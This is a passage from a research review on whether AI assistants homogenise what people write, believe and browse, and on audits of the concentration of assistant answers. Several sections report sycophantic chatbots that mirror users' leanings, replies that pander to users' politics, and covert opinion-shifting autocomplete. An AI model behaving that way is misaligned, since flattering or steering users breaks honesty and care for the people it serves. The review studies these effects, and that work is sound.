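Agreement also has to be strong to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 Americans which way they were leaning on decisions such as how much to invest or give away. Participants discussed some of their decisions with a chatbot before choosing and made the rest without one. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chatbot, perhaps because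 the other 38 per cent included points they had overlooked. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the supportive share rose to 77 per cent, and the gap neither shrank significantly nor widened. These were mostly economic decisions made after a few minutes of conversation, so the results could differ for political identity or months of use.

Even where assistants divide their audience by agreeing with each user, people on the same side may still get the same reasons. Kim and colleagues gave the models a real writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. When all five models wrote for the same person, only 6.8 per cent of their supporting arguments were unique. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4 per cent were unique, compared with 41.0 per cent for the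 people themselves. An assistant that knows its users well could therefore give supporters and opponents of a policy opposite conclusions, but give everyone on the same side much the same arguments.

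## Do people who use assistants become more alike?

Similar answers don't necessarily make the people who read them more alike. Users ask different questions, and they can ignore what they are told. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with either a human or a language model about a decision to help others. They preferred the model's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did when something was at stake. People also consult other sources. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that people who used assistants did so in only about 8 per cent of their browsing sessions.

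How much a group converges depends on how far people move towards an answer and how far the answer already leans towards them. Suppose views on a tax run from 0 to 10 and a user starts at $x$. The assistant's answer takes the position

$$a = c + s(x - c)$$

where $c$ is the answer for someone who has revealed no opinion. If $s$ is 0, everybody gets the same answer, and if $s$ is 1, the answer matches the user's own view. If users then move a fraction $w$ of the way towards the answer, the gap between any two of them becomes

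$$\text{new gap} = \bigl(1 - w(1 - s)\bigr) \times \text{old gap}$$

Suppose two users start at 1 and 9 on a scale, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the assistant's answer. If both get an answer of 5, they end up at 2 and 8, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 6. If the answers lean halfway towards each user, at 3 and 7, the users end up at 1.5 and 8.5. The gap still shrinks, to 7, although each user got an answer on their own side of 5. The gap stays the same if users ignore the assistant, and it widens only if the answers are more extreme than the users.

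### Stories and ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on groups of users. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. Writers were randomly assigned to get no AI help, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five such ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

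Access to one idea raised the stories' ratings by 5.4 per cent for novelty and 3.7 per cent for usefulness, which included potential as a book. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 per cent and usefulness ratings by 9.0 per cent. Writers who had scored low on an earlier word-association test gained the most, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale where 100 means identical. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to five. The scores of unassisted stories spanned 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. However, a single very unusual story could widen the range and make both percentages smaller. Length probably matters less here than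 in other embedding studies, because every writer had the same limit.

This result partly resembles the diversity paradox in recommenders, where each person's range can widen while the range across all users narrows. The stories improved in quality, but the experiment couldn't measure one writer's range of ideas because each writer produced only one story. Both cases involve a conflict of interest. Here, each writer does better by accepting help, but readers get a less varied set of stories.

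*The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, a later article that Doshi and Hauser co-wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports better individual work and less collective diversity in caption contests and collaborative storytelling too. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average increase in similarity at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical piece made with AI is more like other people's work than 63 per cent of the pieces made without it, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

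*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Many of the studies measured similarity with embeddings, so some of the average effect could come from shared style or longer texts rather than shared ideas.

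### After the assistant is gone

If people only copy suggestions, their ideas should become varied again once they work alone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* with 61 students, who did two creative tasks a day for a week. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and 31 of them used ChatGPT on the five days between. A month later, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help.

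ChatGPT improved the students' ideas while they had it, but most of the advantage disappeared on the last day. A month later, their answers were still more similar to one another than the other group's were. Similarity had risen from 0.35 to 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and fallen from 0.36 to 0.33 in the other.

That result needs replication. The gap of 0.06 comes from a single task, and the control group's similarity had varied between 0.30 and 0.48 from day to day. The 31 ChatGPT users form 465 overlapping pairs, so a test that treated the pairs as independent would exaggerate the certainty of the result. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the final task. One gives average novelty scores of 2.40 and 2.56, while another gives a difference of 3.69.

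*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found a similar after-effect when a language model gave people strategies for generating ideas. Their sets of ideas were less diverse while they had the help and afterwards. This may be because people can keep using an approach after they have forgotten the suggestions that came with it. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect persists in their combined data, but these came from only a few studies.

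### Essays and edited prose

An assistant can also change the position a writer takes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70 per cent in neutral essays. If people who would have argued opposite sides both write neutral essays, their essays have become more alike.

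However, the researchers randomised only who had access to the model, and participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 people with access, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied on the model. People with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write their essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem. It would still not show whether people who wrote neutral essays had become neutral themselves.

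Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using the expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions that went in different directions, but the models made larger ones that moved the essays in much the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. In practice, though, writers can reject a model's edits.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts and found that these have weakened since language models became common. When the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts, the traces weakened by even more. They treat the rewriting result as an upper bound, because not every author uses a model and those who do probably use it selectively. Published abstracts have become more alike in this respect, but less than a test of the model alone would predict.

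Whether writers converge also depends on whether they use the same assistant. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), one group used an assistant whose suggestions were positive about the subject, and another used an assistant whose suggestions were critical. Each group covered a narrower set of topics than people writing without an assistant, but the two groups clustered around different topics. A study of either group alone would have found convergence, even though the two groups combined could cover nearly as many topics as the unassisted writers.

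### Opinions and decisions

Many experiments show that AI can change people's opinions, but these changes don't necessarily make people more alike. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, a biased autocomplete tool shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, they still disagree as much as before. Their opinions converge only if the people furthest from the assistant's position move the most.

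Some evidence suggests that people who use assistants become more alike. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on election experiments, reports that chatbots arguing for a candidate moved that candidate's opponents more than supporters, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. This would bring the two sides closer, although strong supporters may have had little room to move further up the scale. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people considered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. The study gave everyone the same AI judgement, so it shows how strongly a shared answer can influence people, but not whether ordinary users would all get the same answer.

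More people can agree on a conclusion even as their views become more spread out. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing position in 21 per cent of cases, but in the fact-checking task their ratings of how strongly they believed a claim moved towards the ends of the scale. More people may have ended up on the correct side while the two sides moved further apart.

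Conlon and Schwardmann provide the clearest measurement of convergence in choices. Across 30 kinds of decision, their mostly supportive chatbot still shrank the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. In the formula above, the gap would shrink by this much if people moved 40 per cent of the way towards answers that leaned halfway towards them.

The same reasoning may reconcile two conflicting accounts of political conversations. *AI Pandering* tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who hinted at their politics, and found that replies moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. An analysis excerpted by The Living Library found that the main assistants nudge people away from extreme positions, even when they have information about the user's politics. Both can be true, since a reply at 7 to a user at 9 leans towards the user's view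 but is less extreme. Neither account shows what happened to real people's opinions, because both describe only what assistants wrote.

Chatbots can bring political opponents closer when designed to do so. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised trials, with 811 and 838 Americans, that found less polarisation, with effects that persisted after a month. Static text reduced polarisation about as much as conversation did. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarised views, and those views became less polarised. Ordinary assistants mostly support the user's view, so we can't infer the effect of everyday use from these trials.

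*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a closer test, a field experiment that would follow people for months. One version of the assistant would avoid mirroring users and present competing perspectives.

### Forecasts

Forecasting sites keep dated records, which might reveal convergence outside the laboratory. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on Metaculus, a site that combines people's probability estimates into a community forecast. The questions opened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and closed well after it. Community forecasts moved toward three language models' predictions, but no more than one would expect if people and models were both approaching the eventual outcome. The variance of the community forecasts did not change significantly either.

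This is weak evidence that forecasters stayed independent. The variance is across questions, so it doesn't measure how much forecasters disagreed on any one question. The later forecasts date from just after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. The models' predictions came from newer systems, including GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted at the time. Spiro estimates that the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. He also notes that Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than the models and so had little reason to defer to them.

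Spiro also warns that the models make similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier work. Part of that correlation arises because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors.

Some convergence would be welcome in forecasting, because forecasts that all move closer to the truth also move closer to each other. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six questions, and those with either of two stronger assistants were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group with a weaker one.

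### Which websites people visit

Browsing data seem to contradict the idea that assistants narrow what people see. Gholami and colleagues used comScore's American panel, which covers 2019 to 2024, to follow 4,394 desktop users who started using an assistant between August 2023 and January 2024. After adoption, the number of distinct websites these users visited each week rose relative to people who hadn't yet adopted one. The increase shrank but lasted through the 12 weeks the researchers tracked. In a separate regression, users visited about eight more distinct websites in a week with ten visits to an assistant than in a week with none.

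The assistant may not have caused the increase. People might start using one when they take on a research project or plan a big purchase, which would send them to more websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a change around the time of adoption.

Even if adoption made each person's browsing more diverse, people could still become more alike, for example if everyone added the same five websites. To test for convergence, the researchers would have to compare the adopters' lists of websites with each other before and after adoption.

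The finding about concentration comes from different data, collected from 226 people who installed tracking software in 2025. For each query, Gholami and colleagues examined the websites a person visited over the next five minutes. Among people who used assistants, the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, averaged almost the same after a query to an assistant (0.639) as after a search (0.644). The paper's stronger claim, that assistants disperse traffic more widely, is based on comparing 0.639 with 0.674, the average for searches by people who didn't use assistants.

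These figures don't show whether different people went to the same places. Suppose 1,000 people each visit two websites equally often after a query. The index is 0.5 for every person, whether they all visit the same two websites or 2,000 different ones between them. If the visits were pooled, the index would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. The five-minute window also includes any websites people opened that the assistant hadn't linked to.

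Usage has changed since the panel ended. No assistant was among the panel's 20 most visited websites in 2024, but ChatGPT was in the top 20 of the 2025 sample. Sessions in that sample that used both an assistant and a search engine covered about 21 websites, compared with 17 for search alone and six for an assistant alone. The early increase in range could have reversed if people now rely on assistants without searching, but much of the difference in websites covered reflects the length of the sessions. After accounting for length, the researchers found no significant difference between assistant-only and search-only sessions.

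Website counts also become less informative as assistants do more of the reading. Someone who reads an answer drawn from ten pages may visit none of them, so a browsing log would record a narrower range of sites even if they had learned more.

### Where convergence is demonstrated

The evidence that people who use assistants become more alike is strongest for things they make with an assistant's help. This may be because a writer can put a suggestion straight into a story, while someone given a restaurant recommendation still has to go there.

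| Outcome | Do users become more alike? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stories and ideas | Yes, by a small amount | Randomised experiments and a meta-analysis |
| Ideas after the assistant is gone | Possibly | A few small studies |
| Written style | Probably | Forced rewriting and changes in published abstracts |
| Positions argued in essays | Uncertain | Heavy users chose to rely on the model |
| Economic decisions | Yes, after a short chat | One large experiment |
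| Political opinions | Yes with chatbots designed for it, unknown in ordinary use | Randomised trials, and analyses of replies |
| Websites visited | Not shown | Data on each person's range, without comparisons between people |
| Restaurants, products and factual knowledge | Only inferred | Counts of what assistants recommend or claim |

Researchers could test this directly for restaurants by giving some residents of a city an assistant, having others use their usual search engine, and comparing how many different places each group visited. The audits of assistants' answers can't replace this test, because diners may ignore most of a list or all pick the same restaurant from it.

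## Why do assistants converge, and does the recommender's feedback loop apply to them?

A recommender learns from clicks and sales, and its operator can re-rank a list that is too concentrated. In Abdollahpouri and colleagues' test, one such method raised coverage from 19 to 52 per cent. An assistant learns mainly from text and usually has no list to re-rank. Its answers can become alike because of that text, how developers tune the model, or how the model picks words.

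### Habits learned from text

The simplest explanation is that a model repeats phrases that were common in its training text, such as "time is a river". Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether models have such preferences before tuning. When they asked an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to complete a metaphor about time, it compared time to anything from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, as if an assistant were speaking, river made up 87 per cent of Llama's metaphors. Thief made up 85 per cent of those from OLMo 3, whose training data is published, and 76 per cent of those from Alibaba's Qwen3.

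Fortier and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 sample answers. Thirty of these showed the form of a metaphor without mentioning any of the five test topics. When they added one example of the model's most common metaphor for each topic, that metaphor made up 48 to 92 per cent of its later answers. When they instead added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. But after five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for time, the model did start using it, so their conclusion that tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong. Commercial tuning sets are far larger, so a phrase could easily recur in them more often than that.

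A metaphor's frequency in the training text does not fully explain the preference either. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone couldn't predict what a model converged on. The untuned models may also have learned some habits from earlier assistants, whose answers are now common online. Reading "Sure! Happy to help." could lead a model to imitate those answers, and then the river metaphor would not come only from human writing.

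Retrieval can counteract these habits by giving the model text it would not have recalled. In Wright and colleagues' study, retrieval raised the effective number of claims by about 70 per cent. But the assistant then depends on what the search provider ranks highly. In the restaurant audit, web search did not widen coverage.

### What tuning adds

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how varied OLMo 3's answers were after each stage of tuning. It covered 15 tasks, from school maths to story writing, and used embeddings to compare 16 answers to each request. The table shows how much of the untuned model's diversity remained.

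| Version of OLMo 3 | After imitating sample answers | After learning from preferred answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons in writing first | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million sample answers written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from Think's first stage and then learned from a wider set of sources, including several OpenAI models. The wider set restored some of the lost diversity, but later training stages removed it again.

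RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but was much less useful. Its variants solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, against 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. A language model acting as judge rated its stories no better than the untuned model's, but chose those of the other two versions more than 97 per cent of the time. The judge may be biased towards familiar stories, so the gap in creative quality is less certain than the gap in maths.

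Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers. Less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on one programming test, so tuning had mostly removed wrong answers there, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. Diversity fell especially far, by 78 per cent, for the Think version on questions about contested values.

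These results also show how different companies' models can become similar. Rival shops rarely train their recommenders on each other's sales, but AI developers use overlapping web text and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models. These common sources could explain some of the blind spots models shared in the restaurant audit, though they don't guarantee agreement. In Fortier and colleagues' test, all three untuned models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but they disagreed about time, nostalgia and hope.

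### Raters' taste for familiar text

Developers also tune models on people's judgements of which answer is better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no more correct. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers scored as equally correct and found that raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that an untuned model assigned a higher probability.

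A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before preference tuning. Tuning typically multiplies it by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. If raters add a familiarity bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ to the reward, then for equally good answers

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

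A model's range of jokes can narrow even if raters don't dislike any of them. Suppose a model knows four equally good jokes and tells them 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. If $\gamma$ is 2, the shares become 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent, and the effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 2.9. If $\gamma$ is 5, the most common joke gets 79 per cent and the effective number falls to 1.8.

The estimates of $\alpha$ were clearly positive, at 0.57 and 0.65 for two untuned models. But the researchers matched the answers only on correctness, and a more familiar answer may also be clearer or better organised. Some of the preference they attribute to familiarity could therefore be due to better writing.

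Raters' judgements play a role similar to clicks in a recommender. But a recommender can learn that one user likes jazz and another likes metal, while preference tuning usually combines everyone's judgements into one model. Tuning does not always narrow a model's answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning on examples can bring a model's diversity closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

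### Picking words, and asking for several answers

Raising a model's temperature makes its choice of words more random, but it adds little variety when one answer already has nearly all the probability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests for which a model should have chosen evenly among several options. More than 94 per cent of calls gave the same option. For some requests, the favourite's score exceeded the alternative's by more than 14 nats, which makes the favourite over a million times as likely at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap, but the favourite is still about 1,100 times as likely.

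A model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to describe the alternatives. "Verbalized sampling" draws on this by asking the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes, and the probability of each. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was when the model was asked for one answer at a time. The table shows the diversity scores, where 100 would mean that the answers had nothing in common.

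| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain came from asking for five answers, especially for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking a model for all the answers. Asking for probabilities may therefore add little on some tasks.

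Asking for several answers somewhat reduced their quality, though less for larger models. It also doesn't necessarily help someone who wants only one joke, because the assistant would have to choose one from the list, and if it always chose the most probable, most of the added variety would disappear. Still, the method recovered about two-thirds of the untuned model's diversity. This contradicts Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that developers can't solve the problem without changing the training. They based that conclusion on a test in which preventing the Think version from reasoning in writing did not restore its diversity, but that is only one way to change how a trained model answers.

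### The links in an assistant's loop

A recommender's feedback loop can run entirely on one company's data. The system in Lee and Hosanagar's retail trial updated every three days from behaviour on the website. An assistant's loop has more steps, because its answer has to influence what someone writes, that text has to reach the web, and a model has to retrieve it or train on it. Retrieval could complete the loop as soon as a search provider lists the new page. Training takes longer. For example, the three versions of GPT-3.5 in the WildChat data date from March 2023, June 2023 and January 2024.

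The researcher Andrew Peterson calls the feared result "knowledge collapse". Wright and colleagues quote his definition, in which people would more and more reach human knowledge through "a partial and increasingly narrow subset of views". The original books and pages could still exist, but fewer people would find them. "Model collapse" is a narrower term for what happens to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output.

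Experiments provide direct evidence for the first link, showing that people put assistants' suggestions into their stories. AI-written text also reaches the web and assistants cite it, but the amount is uncertain. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, a company report, classified 38.9 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-written, and 42.7 per cent in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos found a share of only 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT. Graphite included partly AI-written pages in its count and asked mostly for comparisons of products, businesses and places, while Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment.

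Models do train on other models' answers, as OLMo 3 did, but its developers chose those answers deliberately. OLMo 3's training therefore doesn't show that ordinary users' AI-assisted writing has made later models narrower, which is the link the feedback loop depends on most.

### Why human text matters

Models can lose rare answers by chance when they learn from their own output. Graphite gives the example of rolling a die ten times and making a new die that matches the results. There is a 73 per cent chance that at least one number never comes up, and the new die can never roll a missing number. Real data can bring it back. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises proofs that variety inevitably disappears if AI-written text replaces all the training data in each round, but that a model can remain stable if developers add AI-written text to their existing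 real data.

The same principle limits the effect of a taste for familiar answers. Suppose people always compare time to a river in 60 per cent of their metaphors and to a thief in the rest. Assistants write a fraction $m$ of new metaphors, and each new model learns from the latest metaphors and then favours the more common one, with $\gamma = 2$. If $p_t$ is the river's share of the metaphors in round $t$, then

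$$p_{t+1} = 0.6(1-m) + m\,\frac{p_t^2}{p_t^2 + (1-p_t)^2}$$

| Share of new metaphors written by assistants | River's long-run share of all metaphors | River's long-run share of assistants' metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 69% |
| 20% | 63% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

At 20 per cent, the loop adds only five percentage points to the assistants' own preference for rivers. Most of the convergence comes from tuning and would occur without the loop. If people started copying assistants, however, the 60 per cent would also rise and strengthen the loop. A recommender's loop is limited in a similar way, because customers who ignore its recommendations keep adding independent choices to its data.

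### When assistants retrieve their own answers

Graphite simulated the faster version of the loop, in which a model retrieves its own writing. The company has a prompt-tracking tool and probably a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026), an academic version of the simulation, reports the same main result.

Graphite ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. A model wrote ten answers based on these pages, then turned one or more of the answers into online articles. The articles replaced some of the original pages or joined them in a searchable collection, and the model answered the question again. Of the simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. For questions such as which streamers are best, collapse meant all ten answers named exactly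 the same ones. For more general questions, it meant the compared answers were all paraphrases of each other.

The most realistic version kept the original pages in the collection. Across 742 questions comparing products, places and the like, the share with identical sets of names rose from 7 to 74 per cent. In another version, nine runs of the same question about streamers each ended with different names. Which names remained therefore depended on early luck, as in the two-urn model.

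The models cited 38.9 per cent of articles based on their own answers to the same question, compared with 9.4 per cent of other AI-written pages and 7.4 per cent of human-written ones. After accounting for eight ratings of quality, having written an article still raised a model's chance of citing it by 26 percentage points. AI-written text in general had no such advantage, so an article by another model, or one answering a different question, might have much less effect.

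Graphite added no new human writing during the simulations. It also assumed that someone would turn the model's answer into an article and publish it, and that the article would compete with only a few other pages, whereas on the web it would have to outrank thousands. The simulations show that retrieval can create a strong loop under these conditions, but not how often these conditions occur.

### The lock-in hypothesis

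*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a feedback loop in people's beliefs. Each person collects independent evidence about some fact and also consults an assistant. The assistant learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a combined belief back to them. People treat this as new evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the assistant earlier.

Suppose an assistant gives the confidence of each of its $n$ users a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the assistant's confidence a weight of $\lambda_2$. One extra unit of confidence from a user adds $\lambda_1$ to the assistant's confidence, which then adds $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to that of every user, for a total of $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this total is greater than 1, the group becomes more confident each time the same evidence circulates. Confidence then grows so fast that new evidence can't correct early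 mistakes, and the group settles on a false belief. With 100 users, an early error fades if both weights are 0.09, because 0.81 units return, but persists if both are 0.11, because 1.21 units return.

This threshold seems very easy to reach with millions of users, but only because the model adds up their confidence. If the assistant averages it instead, $\lambda_1$ is $1/n$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, so lock-in would require people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues recognise that people may give less weight to each member of a larger group, and that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge could counteract the loop.

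They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, giving them opinions from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, which was the same model with access to all their opinions. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

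The third test used WildChat's records of 837,989 conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas in users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5. At all three version changes they could test, the trend in diversity turned downward. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, version changes appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures used, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

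A new version might attract different questions because it is better at some tasks, so the downward turns don't show that it learned from earlier users. The messages also show what people asked about rather than what they believed. Qiu and colleagues call the results early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

### Would more models slow the loop?

If every assistant came from one model, its mistakes could spread without anything to correct them. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether dividing the training data among several models would help. They trained 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, each on a different part of a collection of Wikipedia text. In each of ten rounds, the copies generated new text, which the researchers pooled and divided among them for the next round of training.

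Hodel and West measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over the ten rounds, groups of four did best. The group of 16 started poorly, since each copy had little data, but improved over time. More models still helped when the researchers added 10 per cent original text in each round, and the advantage was greater with a larger model.

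This supports having different models, but not necessarily having more companies make them. The copies differed because they had separate training data, while companies' models learn from much of the same web. The experiment also measured prediction accuracy rather than the variety of answers, and its models had at most about 350 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

### Has diversity fallen?

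Wright and colleagues found that newer models were more varied than older ones in most model families between late 2022 and 2025. A strong feedback loop should have made them less varied, so this counts against a loop strong enough to outweigh every other change. Better models and tuning could still hide a weaker loop.

Diversity between companies' models, by contrast, may have fallen. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on 100 more varied requests. The researchers did not account for length and treated each list of uses as one text, so longer lists from newer models could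 explain some of the larger fall.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, on three measures, each model's answers became more similar to one another but less similar to other models' answers.

These findings are easier to reconcile because the studies compared different things. Wright and colleagues counted a model's claims over 200 different requests, while Patel and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same request. A model can learn to say more about a topic overall and still answer any one question much as its competitors do. None of the three studies isolates the effect of training on AI-written text, so a rise or fall in similarity can't by itself show whether the loop is operating.

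## How should the concentration of a deployed assistant be measured?

To tell whether an assistant's answers are becoming more concentrated, researchers need a measurement that reflects what its users see and that someone else can repeat a year later. Suppose they want to know whether it recommends the same few brands to most people who ask about running shoes. They have to decide which questions to ask, for what kind of user, how many times and through which version of the product, and each decision can change the result.

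### Choosing the questions

An audit should weight each question by how often people ask it. Suppose 90 per cent of people ask about shoes for beginners, and the assistant names one brand in 30 per cent of its answers to them. The other 10 per cent ask about marathon shoes, and it names the same brand in 90 per cent of those answers. An audit that weighted the two questions equally would conclude that 60 per cent of people see the brand, but the true figure is 36 per cent.

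Only the company that runs an assistant knows how often users ask each kind of question. *Don't Measure Once* points out that AI companies give outsiders no equivalent of Google's tool for monitoring searches, so auditors use substitutes for real user questions. For *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) turned Google search terms into 80 questions about four Italian industries. They drew the terms at random across levels of search volume, so a rare question counts as much as a common one unless the analyst adds weights.

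*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 117 product questions from WildChat and a similar collection of real conversations. The wording is authentic, but technology enthusiasts are overrepresented, so the collections can't show how common each question is. The study also excludes very specific questions and questions that mention a place, which probably get the most varied answers.

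### Varying the wording and the user

*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of a question changes which brands an assistant lists. Overlap between two lists was scored on a scale where 1 means they are identical. It was 0.50 to 0.61 when the same question was repeated exactly, and 0.29 when it was reworded, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customers). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had an overlap of 0.33 on an identical question, so rewording changed the brands about as much as switching to another company's model did. An audit that uses only one wording could mistake a quirk of that wording for a difference between assistants. It would also make an assistant look more concentrated than it is for the public, who ask in many different ways.

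The size of the wording effect is uncertain, because the repeats and the rewordings used different sets of questions, and the researchers work for Unusual, a vendor in this field. When a rewording added a requirement, such as software for a start-up with under 50 people, the overlap fell to 0.135. Part of that drop is appropriate, because a good adviser would change its recommendations to fit the new requirement. Auditors should therefore vary the wording of each need and treat different needs as separate questions.

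ChatGPT's memory also uses people's histories to personalise its answers, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 35 per cent of the time in these accounts, but 93 per cent of the time through the programming interface (API), which developers use to send requests directly to a model. An audit that used only the API would have overstated Tesla's exposure by a factor of 2.7. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since the consumer products differ from the API in other ways, and both models are now old.

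Recruiting hundreds of people for every audit is expensive, so researchers often simulate users. In the same study, adding an invented profile to each question tended to make the answers more varied than real users' answers, while adding somebody's past conversations made them less varied. Auditors could use a small group of real users to check which simulation comes closest. Changing one detail at a time also helps, as when Monaco and colleagues compared two buyers who differed only in their attitude to price.

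### Testing the product people use

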